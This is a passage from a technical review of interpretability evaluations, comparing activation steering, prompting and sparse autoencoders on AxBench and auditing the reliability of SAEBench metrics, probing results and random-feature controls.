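Only prompting scores much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one (1.07 versus 0.71). LoReFT nearly matches prompting on the smaller model but is well behind on the larger one. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the concepts and layers also differ between them. But larger models usually follow instructions better, which directly helps prompting and has no obvious benefit for a fixed vector.

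DiffMean beats SAEs on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, which is a narrower lead than the averages suggest. The weakest methods are harder to judge because the steering table doesn't include a random vector or the unsteered model as a baseline. Without one, readers can't tell whether the linear probe's score of 0.098 is better than no steering.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a direction captures a concept. It matters much less in everyday use, because the developers have already done the training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting's lead matters for most practical uses, and they describe steering with SAEs as "controlled damage" to the model.

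AxBench also gives prompting some help that a casual user wouldn't have. GPT-4o-mini writes a custom prompt for each concept, with instructions to get the concept in even if it seems out of place. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured how much a well-written prompt is worth. Their suite, SteerScope, reuses AxBench's concepts with newly generated training examples, and covers 23 methods plus a random control. The table gives some of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered model on the same scale of 0 to 2:

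| Method | Concept rating gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| SSV | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The fixed template gains less than the custom prompt and loses almost three times as much relevance. It still does better overall than DiffMean and ReFT-r1, so good wording explains only part of prompting's lead.

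*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) presents A-PSR, a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations and gets more of the concept into the answers than prompting does. Yang and colleagues averaged 11 side effects of steering, including losses in general knowledge, mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma models, every activation-steering method that beat prompting on the concept rating also had worse side effects on average. A user who needs the concept to be unmistakable might still accept those side effects and choose A-PSR, since prompting has no setting for making the concept stronger. The case for DiffMean and ReFT-r1 is weaker because, in the table, they gain less than the custom prompt and also do more harm.

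Steering also carried over to other languages less well than prompting. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, custom prompts kept all of their improvement in the overall AxBench-style score, while A-PSR kept 92%, ReFT-r1 66% and DiffMean 46%.

How far steering trails prompting also depends on which methods count as steering. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, while Yang and colleagues list it as an activation-steering method, which is reasonable because it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. If LoReFT counts as steering, then steering ties with prompting on AxBench for the smaller model.

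#### The choice of concepts

Another criticism of AxBench is that its concepts happen to suit prompting. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts taken from SAE labels are often very specific, and that steering works better with broad ones. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts at three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to express personal autonomy at the broadest level, express it by describing decisions as self-made at the next, and include the word "self-authored" at the narrowest.

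The scores below are for the personality concepts on Gemma-2-9B. They use the same kind of harmonic mean as AxBench, but on a scale of 0 to 4. RePS is a newer method that trains a steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| DiffMean | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
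| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

DiffMean matches prompting on the first two levels but is useless on the third. A likely reason is that adding the same vector at every token can shift the tone of a whole answer but is poorly suited to producing one particular word. Xu and colleagues think this pattern helps explain why prompting does so well on AxBench. They may be right, but how well steering achieves broad goals depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt with three worked examples beat both DiffMean and RePS on broad goals in all three of the benchmark's subject areas.

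SteerEval's training data might also have helped DiffMean. The two examples in each pair answer the same question with as few differences in wording as possible, so the difference between their average activations contains little besides the concept. In AxBench, that difference also includes any differences between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's. But the pairing can't be the whole explanation, because SteerScope also pairs answers to the same instruction, and DiffMean does poorly there.

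Unlike AxBench, SteerEval also includes the unsteered model as a baseline. That model scores 1.01 out of 4 on the second level because some of its ordinary answers already fit the description.

### The benchmark authors' own method

Wu and colleagues designed the test and also entered ReFT-r1, which came out as the best of the eight steering methods. ReFT-r1 learns one direction w for both of AxBench's tasks. Its detection score at each token is h · w, with negative values set to zero. During training, it averages the k highest detection scores in the passage and adds w to every activation with that average as the strength:

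h′ = h + (average of the top k scores) × w

Training then adjusts w to make the positive answers more likely and penalizes detection scores outside the top k. The direction is therefore trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it, whereas a probe is trained only to detect it.

People who build a benchmark can unintentionally favour their own method because they understand it better than its rivals. Wu and colleagues reported that theirs, ReFT-r1, lost to prompting and fine-tuning, which is some reassurance about their honesty. The comparison between ReFT-r1 and the other steering methods is less reliable because, to save computing time, they chose the training settings for all the single-direction methods by detection scores, even though half of the benchmark tests steering. Settings that work well for detection may work badly for steering, as the linear probe's results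 suggest.

The setup in AxBench seems to have greatly lowered SSV's score. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, AxBench gave SSV a steering score of 0.001 and ReFT-r1 a score of 0.509. At the same layer, Yang and colleagues found that SSV improved the same kind of score by at least 0.1 and raised the concept rating slightly more than ReFT-r1 did. ReFT-r1 did less harm to relevance and fluency, so it may well be the better method, but the gap is far smaller than in AxBench. The two suites used different training data, so tuning may not be the only cause, but SSV's AxBench score is a weak baseline either way.

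### How much of the SAE result comes from poor labels?

A wrong label makes a useful latent score badly on AxBench. Suppose a latent responds to complaints about hotels, but Neuronpedia labels it "references to travel". GPT-4o-mini then writes examples about travel in general, and the judge looks for travel in the steered answers. The latent does badly on both concept detection and steering, even though it might steer very well towards hotel complaints.

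Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels at least partly explain the low SAE scores. In their results, choosing latents with labelled examples closes about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and DiffMean, which suggests that poor labels cause most of the problem there. Latents chosen this way steer no better, so poor labels don't readily explain the low steering scores.

#### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

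Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*: some latents mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. When they turned up a latent that responds to the word "primary", the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from that word. Another latent promotes words about hair, and turning it up to a suitable strength produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

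To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The latent's output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. Latents with high output scores were rarely the ones that responded most clearly to their own words in the input, which fits the AxBench result that selecting latents by detection failed.

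They then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B and dropped every latent with an output score below 0.1. The last three rows of the table are the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
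| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered SAEs score around three times as high as in AxBench, and at layer 31 they overtake ReFT-r1. But the rerun alone, before any filtering, accounts for three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 and a bit less than a third at layer 20.

Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher scores in the rerun. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also combined the ratings in a different order, which can raise the score but never lower it. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages those means, whereas they averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer expresses the concept but ignores the question, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another answers the question without the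 concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both answers score 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. AxBench's order is better because neither answer is useful. The baselines in the table kept their original scores, so the comparison unfairly favors SAEs.

Filtering out a latent also removes its concept, so the filtered score averages only over concepts that SAEs can steer towards, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. In a separate sample of latents, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. A fairer comparison would rescore prompting and LoRA on only the remaining concepts.

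Later tests of latent selection have had mixed results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and steering scores rose on all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters on 500 pairs of concepts and latents from Gemma-2-2B, taking into account the share of concepts each filter kept. Its own filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by output score, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing filter and uses a smaller model, but it suggests that the output score is less dependable than it first appeared.

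#### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They compared the predictions with the users' tags using an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) adjusted for how common each tag was. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.

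Their steering test on Gemma-2-9B resembles AxBench's but differs in several ways:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written labels | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Latents | Sampled from Neuronpedia's list | The 50 best matches |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Add the latent's direction | Fix the latent at a set value |
| Instructions used to choose the strength | 5 | 15 at a time, in repeated cross-validation |

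With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still scored higher. It also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to interpret than a typical Neuronpedia label. The paper's subtitle says SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and they did beat DiffMean's AxBench score, but not prompting. The method also worked on layer 17 and on four forums not used to develop it. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where attempts to get the SAEs to steer well were unsuccessful.

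Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent and describe this as a change from AxBench, which they say used a single strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every method and concept, so the two studies differ mainly in how many instructions they used to choose it. Better tuning doesn't seem to explain the improvement anyway, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. That result also makes it more likely that the high unfiltered scores in Arad and colleagues' rerun came from how they judged and averaged the answers.

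Some of the improvement comes from selecting better latents rather than from the new labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested their selected latents with the old Neuronpedia labels, the latents still steered better than random ones with the same kind of label. The output score contributed only modestly to this selection effect, so most of it came from matching latents to tags.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have lowered SAEs' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that it rated 0 for the concept despite a clear connection, such as a code comment in Spanish when the concept was Spain. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some questions, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

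The comparison with LoRA is the least certain part of the result. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too, in which case SAEs would still be behind. AxBench also starts with a list of concepts and tests whether the SAE can steer towards each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the latents that best match a tag. Their result is good evidence that SAEs contain some latents that steer well. But a user who already has a concept in mind needs a good latent for that particular concept, and AxBench's procedure tests this more closely.

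## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks and how well they rank methods

Unlike AxBench, which compares SAEs with other kinds of methods, SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) mainly compares SAEs with each other. Its main result is that the Matryoshka SAE, a recent design, reconstructs activations slightly worse than its rivals but separates concepts better. The Matryoshka design did better on five metrics. Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using two of the five.

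Before SAEBench, most papers evaluated a new SAE by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. This is easy to measure, but an SAE can score well without revealing anything about the model. With an unlimited dictionary, for example, it could store a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1.

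### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it is active |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept |
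| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Whether a latent misses cases it should cover |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves others alone |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing some latents cures a classifier of a bias |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents spares other concepts |
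| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |

SAEBench's baseline suite contains more than 200 trained SAEs, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on two models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Anyone with a new design can therefore train it on that data and compare it fairly with the baselines. The researchers recommend doing this at several L0 values because many of the scores depend heavily on L0.

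#### Detecting a concept

Sparse probing starts with labelled texts, such as biographies of nurses and of people in other professions. The benchmark averages each latent's strength over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups. It then trains a simple classifier on those k latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. The main results use k = 1, so a high score means a single latent nearly matches the concept. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues used k raw entries of the activation vector instead of k latents. This scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE did significantly better.

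Feature absorption is a side effect of training an SAE to activate few latents at once. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer latent by leaving the first off whenever the second is on. Anyone relying on the "starts with S" latent would then miss "short" for no obvious reason.

To measure absorption, the benchmark trains an ordinary probe for each first letter and treats its direction as the true one. It then works out how much each latent contributes along that direction:

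absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of the letter's main latents)

If the "short" latent contributes 3 units along the S direction and the "starts with S" latent contributes 1, the absorption is 3/4. The published score is 1 minus the average absorption, so higher is better.

#### Changing one thing at a time

RAVEL, which comes from an earlier benchmark, tests whether an SAE can edit one fact about an entity. The model reads a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, and the SAE converts both activations into latents. A trained mask selects the latents that seem to encode the country. The benchmark copies their values from Tokyo to Paris and converts the result back into an activation, and the model continues from there. The "cause" score measures how often the model now places Paris in Japan, and the "isolation" score measures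 how often it still says that Parisians speak French. The overall score is the average of the two. Karvonen and colleagues give a reference ceiling of 0.87, from a supervised method that learns its own directions. In Chanin's tests, an SAE from Gemma Scope scored 0.706.

SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. It learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns gender. The benchmark sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score uses the same scaling between a floor and a ceiling as the formal-English example:

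SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and a probe trained on unbiased data reaches 95%, the score is 10/25 = 0.40.

TPP extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The benchmark trains a probe for each profession, finds the latents that matter most to one of them and sets those latents to zero:

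TPP = average accuracy lost by the targeted probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

If the accountant probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3, the score is 0.17. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the benchmark removes. That number ranges from 2 to 500, and the main results use 20.

#### Tasks that SAEs lose

Methods that don't use an SAE do better on several SAEBench tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks because they wanted to cover many different qualities of an SAE. They also regard some tasks, including sparse probing and absorption, as diagnostic tests rather than practical problems. The appendix they cite for details doesn't list the tasks on which other methods beat SAEs, or by how much. It gives only the RAVEL ceiling, the unbiased probe used in SCR and a baseline made from principal components. SAEBench can therefore help a user choose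 the best SAE, but it provides little evidence about whether an SAE is the right tool.

### The case for Matryoshka SAEs

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the activation using its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, also has to do it with only the first part of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the training loss as a sum over nested dictionary sizes m:

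loss = Σ (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m)

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m is the penalty for using many of them. The formula omits a small extra term that keeps latents from going unused. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so they tend to learn broad concepts. This should discourage absorption, because a broad latent that switched off whenever a specific one was active would worsen the reconstruction from the early latents alone.

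At L0 values of about 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did worse on reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK, two designs that set all but the strongest latents to zero, so ranking by reconstruction alone would have produced a different winner. As dictionary size increased, most other designs got worse at disentanglement and Matryoshka's advantage grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger ordinary dictionaries split one concept into many narrow latents.

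Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage at L0 values above 200, and their lead on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Pythia result to the model's smaller size, since it may not represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing, which people already do without them. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and they tried ten settings for each. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

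The comparison imitates a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this procedure first with only the five standard methods and then with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes can worsen the test result, because the practitioner may choose one that won narrowly on the validation data by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might stop a probe from learning noise. They tested probes with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with wrong labels on up to half the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

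They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering several SAE probes at once makes a practitioner more likely to be misled by luck. But SAE probes also lost in a direct comparison between the best SAE probe and the best baseline.

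#### A lead that depended on the baseline

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the whole text on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

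The ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. The Anthropic group's baseline had used the whole text by taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector across all tokens, which works poorly because single entries usually have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns how much weight to give each token. When both kinds of probe could use either the last token or the whole text, SAE probes won on 8.7% of the datasets.

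In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. An earlier post on the project was originally subtitled "What is it good for? Absolutely something!", but they later changed the title and added a note that their results had become substantially more negative.

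#### Objections to the probing test

Readers of the post reasonably objected that all the main experiments used layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen because ordinary probes did best there. A concept might have a clean latent at another layer, and using the wrong layer would hurt an SAE probe more than an ordinary probe, which can combine many weak signals. Another commenter accepted this in principle but doubted that it would make much difference.

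The other objection is that SAEs aren't mainly meant for probing. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, while an SAE might reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. In one case, researchers examining a latent noticed sentences in a grammar dataset that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, though the SAE made them easier to notice.

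The SAE latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that a panel of language models judged mislabelled. But the two had about the same accuracy on the whole test set when scored against the panel's labels, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as probes, but they provide much less evidence about using SAEs for discovery.

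#### From the paper to the benchmark

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAEs make better probes, using SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained. They compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Karvonen and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute evaluations to SAEBench, which later gained a version of this test called sae-probes. This version uses all 113 datasets and chooses each probe's settings by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data to test them.

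### How much a score changes when nothing else does

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, so that anyone who repeats an evaluation gets the same score. Fixing the random seed achieves this, but it also hides how much the score depends on the seed, which affects details such as which examples the benchmark samples. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, ran six of its evaluations five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, with a new seed each time. The SAE never changed, so any variation in the scores was noise.

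| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
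| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise. If a score has standard deviation σ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 σ.

If σ were known exactly, the usual 95% test would require a gap of 1.96 of these standard deviations. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, and it could easily be too low. The t-distribution allows for this. With five runs it has four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

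smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086 for SCR with 500 latents removed and 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008 for sae-probes at k = 5. A gap of 0.05 between two SAEs would be too small to distinguish them on SCR, but more than six times the threshold on sae-probes. On TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold is almost as large as the average score.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. On an SAE for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents removed was 0.060. That puts the smallest reliable difference at 0.236, which is larger than the SAE's average score of 0.222.

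By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.27s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.46s. (The audit gives 1.6s and 1.0s, but those figures don't follow from the formula.) For SCR with 500 latents removed, five runs would lower the threshold from 0.086 to about 0.032. A full SAEBench evaluation takes just under two hours on one consumer graphics card, so five runs are practical for a few SAEs but would take a long time for hundreds.

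This kind of noise probably doesn't explain the Matryoshka result. Karvonen and colleagues describe leads of 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. In Chanin's test, the SAE had an average SCR of 0.263 with 20 latents removed, and the smallest reliable difference was about 0.03. A 30% lead over that average would be about 0.08, more than twice the smallest reliable difference. The more serious question is whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

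### Scores that fall as training proceeds

An SAE should generally get better as it trains, so its scores should improve too. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Scores improved on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and overall RAVEL. But TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs when the benchmark removed 50 or more latents. When it removed only 10, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, but not for both Matryoshka SAEs.

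A score that falls with longer training could mean that the metric is wrong. It could also mean that training spreads a concept over more latents, so that removing a fixed number of them has less effect. Testing which explanation is right requires SAEs whose quality is known.

#### Testing the metrics on known features

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated the activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384 features. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". SAEs are trained on these activations without the list, and researchers can then check how closely their latents match it.

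For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and ranked them by each benchmark score and by how closely their directions matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's ranking and the true-feature ranking, which is 1 if the orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
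|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing ranks SAEs fairly well. Its correlation is lower at k = 16, probably because almost every SAE scores above 0.99 there, which makes them hard to rank. SCR with 500 latents removed tends to give worse SAEs higher scores. It seems to do better with 10 removed, but even then 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features.

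TPP doesn't have a good setting either. With 10 latents removed, it rises during training but is unrelated to the true ranking. With 100 or 500 removed, it is somewhat related to the true ranking but falls during training. It also correlates more strongly with SAE quality on features that the SAEs were too small to cover, where a sound metric should show little correlation.

Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid both SCR and TPP. The evidence against TPP is consistent, but the evidence against SCR is strongest when 50 or more latents are removed. The SAEBench paper based its main results on removing 20, where SCR still correlated positively with true quality. Artificial features may also differ from real ones in ways nobody has identified.

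Dropping both SCR and TPP would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six audited evaluations able to detect when an SAE's latents write the wrong directions. In another test, Chanin created this fault by shuffling the directions an SAE uses to rebuild activations. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP also collapsed, and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. Subtler controls are also hard to detect with some metrics, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on several tests.

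### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare a design with a slightly modified version of itself, so a useful metric has to detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three training seeds each. This made it possible to divide the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuations during training.

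The sparse autoencoder variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric as a separate score. In simulations with pure noise, a score exceeded that threshold in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and the overall RAVEL score.

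For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored highest with each training seed. Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't add evidence for it. The variants may also be about equally good in most respects, in which case we shouldn't expect a metric to separate them. Either way, a researcher who trained each variant once and picked the highest score would often pick a variant that came first because of its seed.

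The metrics agreed moderately with each other when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the similar Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08.

### Where this leaves the Matryoshka result

Without SCR and TPP, three of the original five metrics still favour Matryoshka SAEs. RAVEL and sparse probing did reasonably well in the audit, and Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric because it tests for one specific fault.

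*SynthSAEBench* adds support that doesn't depend on any of these metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected the true feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Logistic regression probes reached 0.974, so the gap between SAEs and probes that Kantamneni and colleagues found also appears when the true features are known.

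The synthetic test may favour Matryoshka SAEs, because most of the test's features form the kind of hierarchy these SAEs were designed to handle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also improved the Matryoshka training method, which raised its scores, especially at low L0. Even so, Matryoshka SAEs probably separate concepts better than the other designs, but there is less evidence for this than SAEBench first seemed to provide.

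Small changes to the Matryoshka design are harder to test. SAEBench provides plenty of trained SAEs for comparison, but on most of the scores, the differences would mainly reflect the random seed. Releasing more SAEs wouldn't solve this, because the metrics still couldn't reliably distinguish the modified SAE from the baseline. Chanin suggests more varied datasets and more reliable probe training, the two changes that seem to have made sae-probes steadier than the original sparse probing test.

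## Random-feature and PCA controls for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench can show that one SAE scores higher than another, but both could score well without having learned anything about the model. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check latents against, so researchers need to run a minimal baseline, such as random directions, through the same tests. If random directions score as well as trained ones, a high score does not show that training found the right directions.

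Comparing a sparse autoencoder with a random control is informative only if the control is random in the property that the test measures. What we can conclude from the recent controls therefore depends on what they could still learn.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen themselves. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. The researchers measured reconstruction by

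explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. To measure recovery, they found the latent closest to each true feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A cosine above 0.8 indicated a good match.

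When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

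TopK fixes the number of active latents for each activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the looser rule leaves more room for wrong solutions. TopK found nearly all the features, which shows they were recoverable, so the other designs must have failed because of how they train.

The ranking of designs may not carry over to other settings. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on that data, but they measured when latents were active rather than the latents' directions, and they had improved the Matryoshka training method.

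### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active and how strongly. Its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction.

| Control | What stays random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every latent's direction | The whole encoder |
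| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, which must stay within cosine 0.8 of their random start | The whole encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights, and so the pattern each latent responds to | The activation threshold and every direction |

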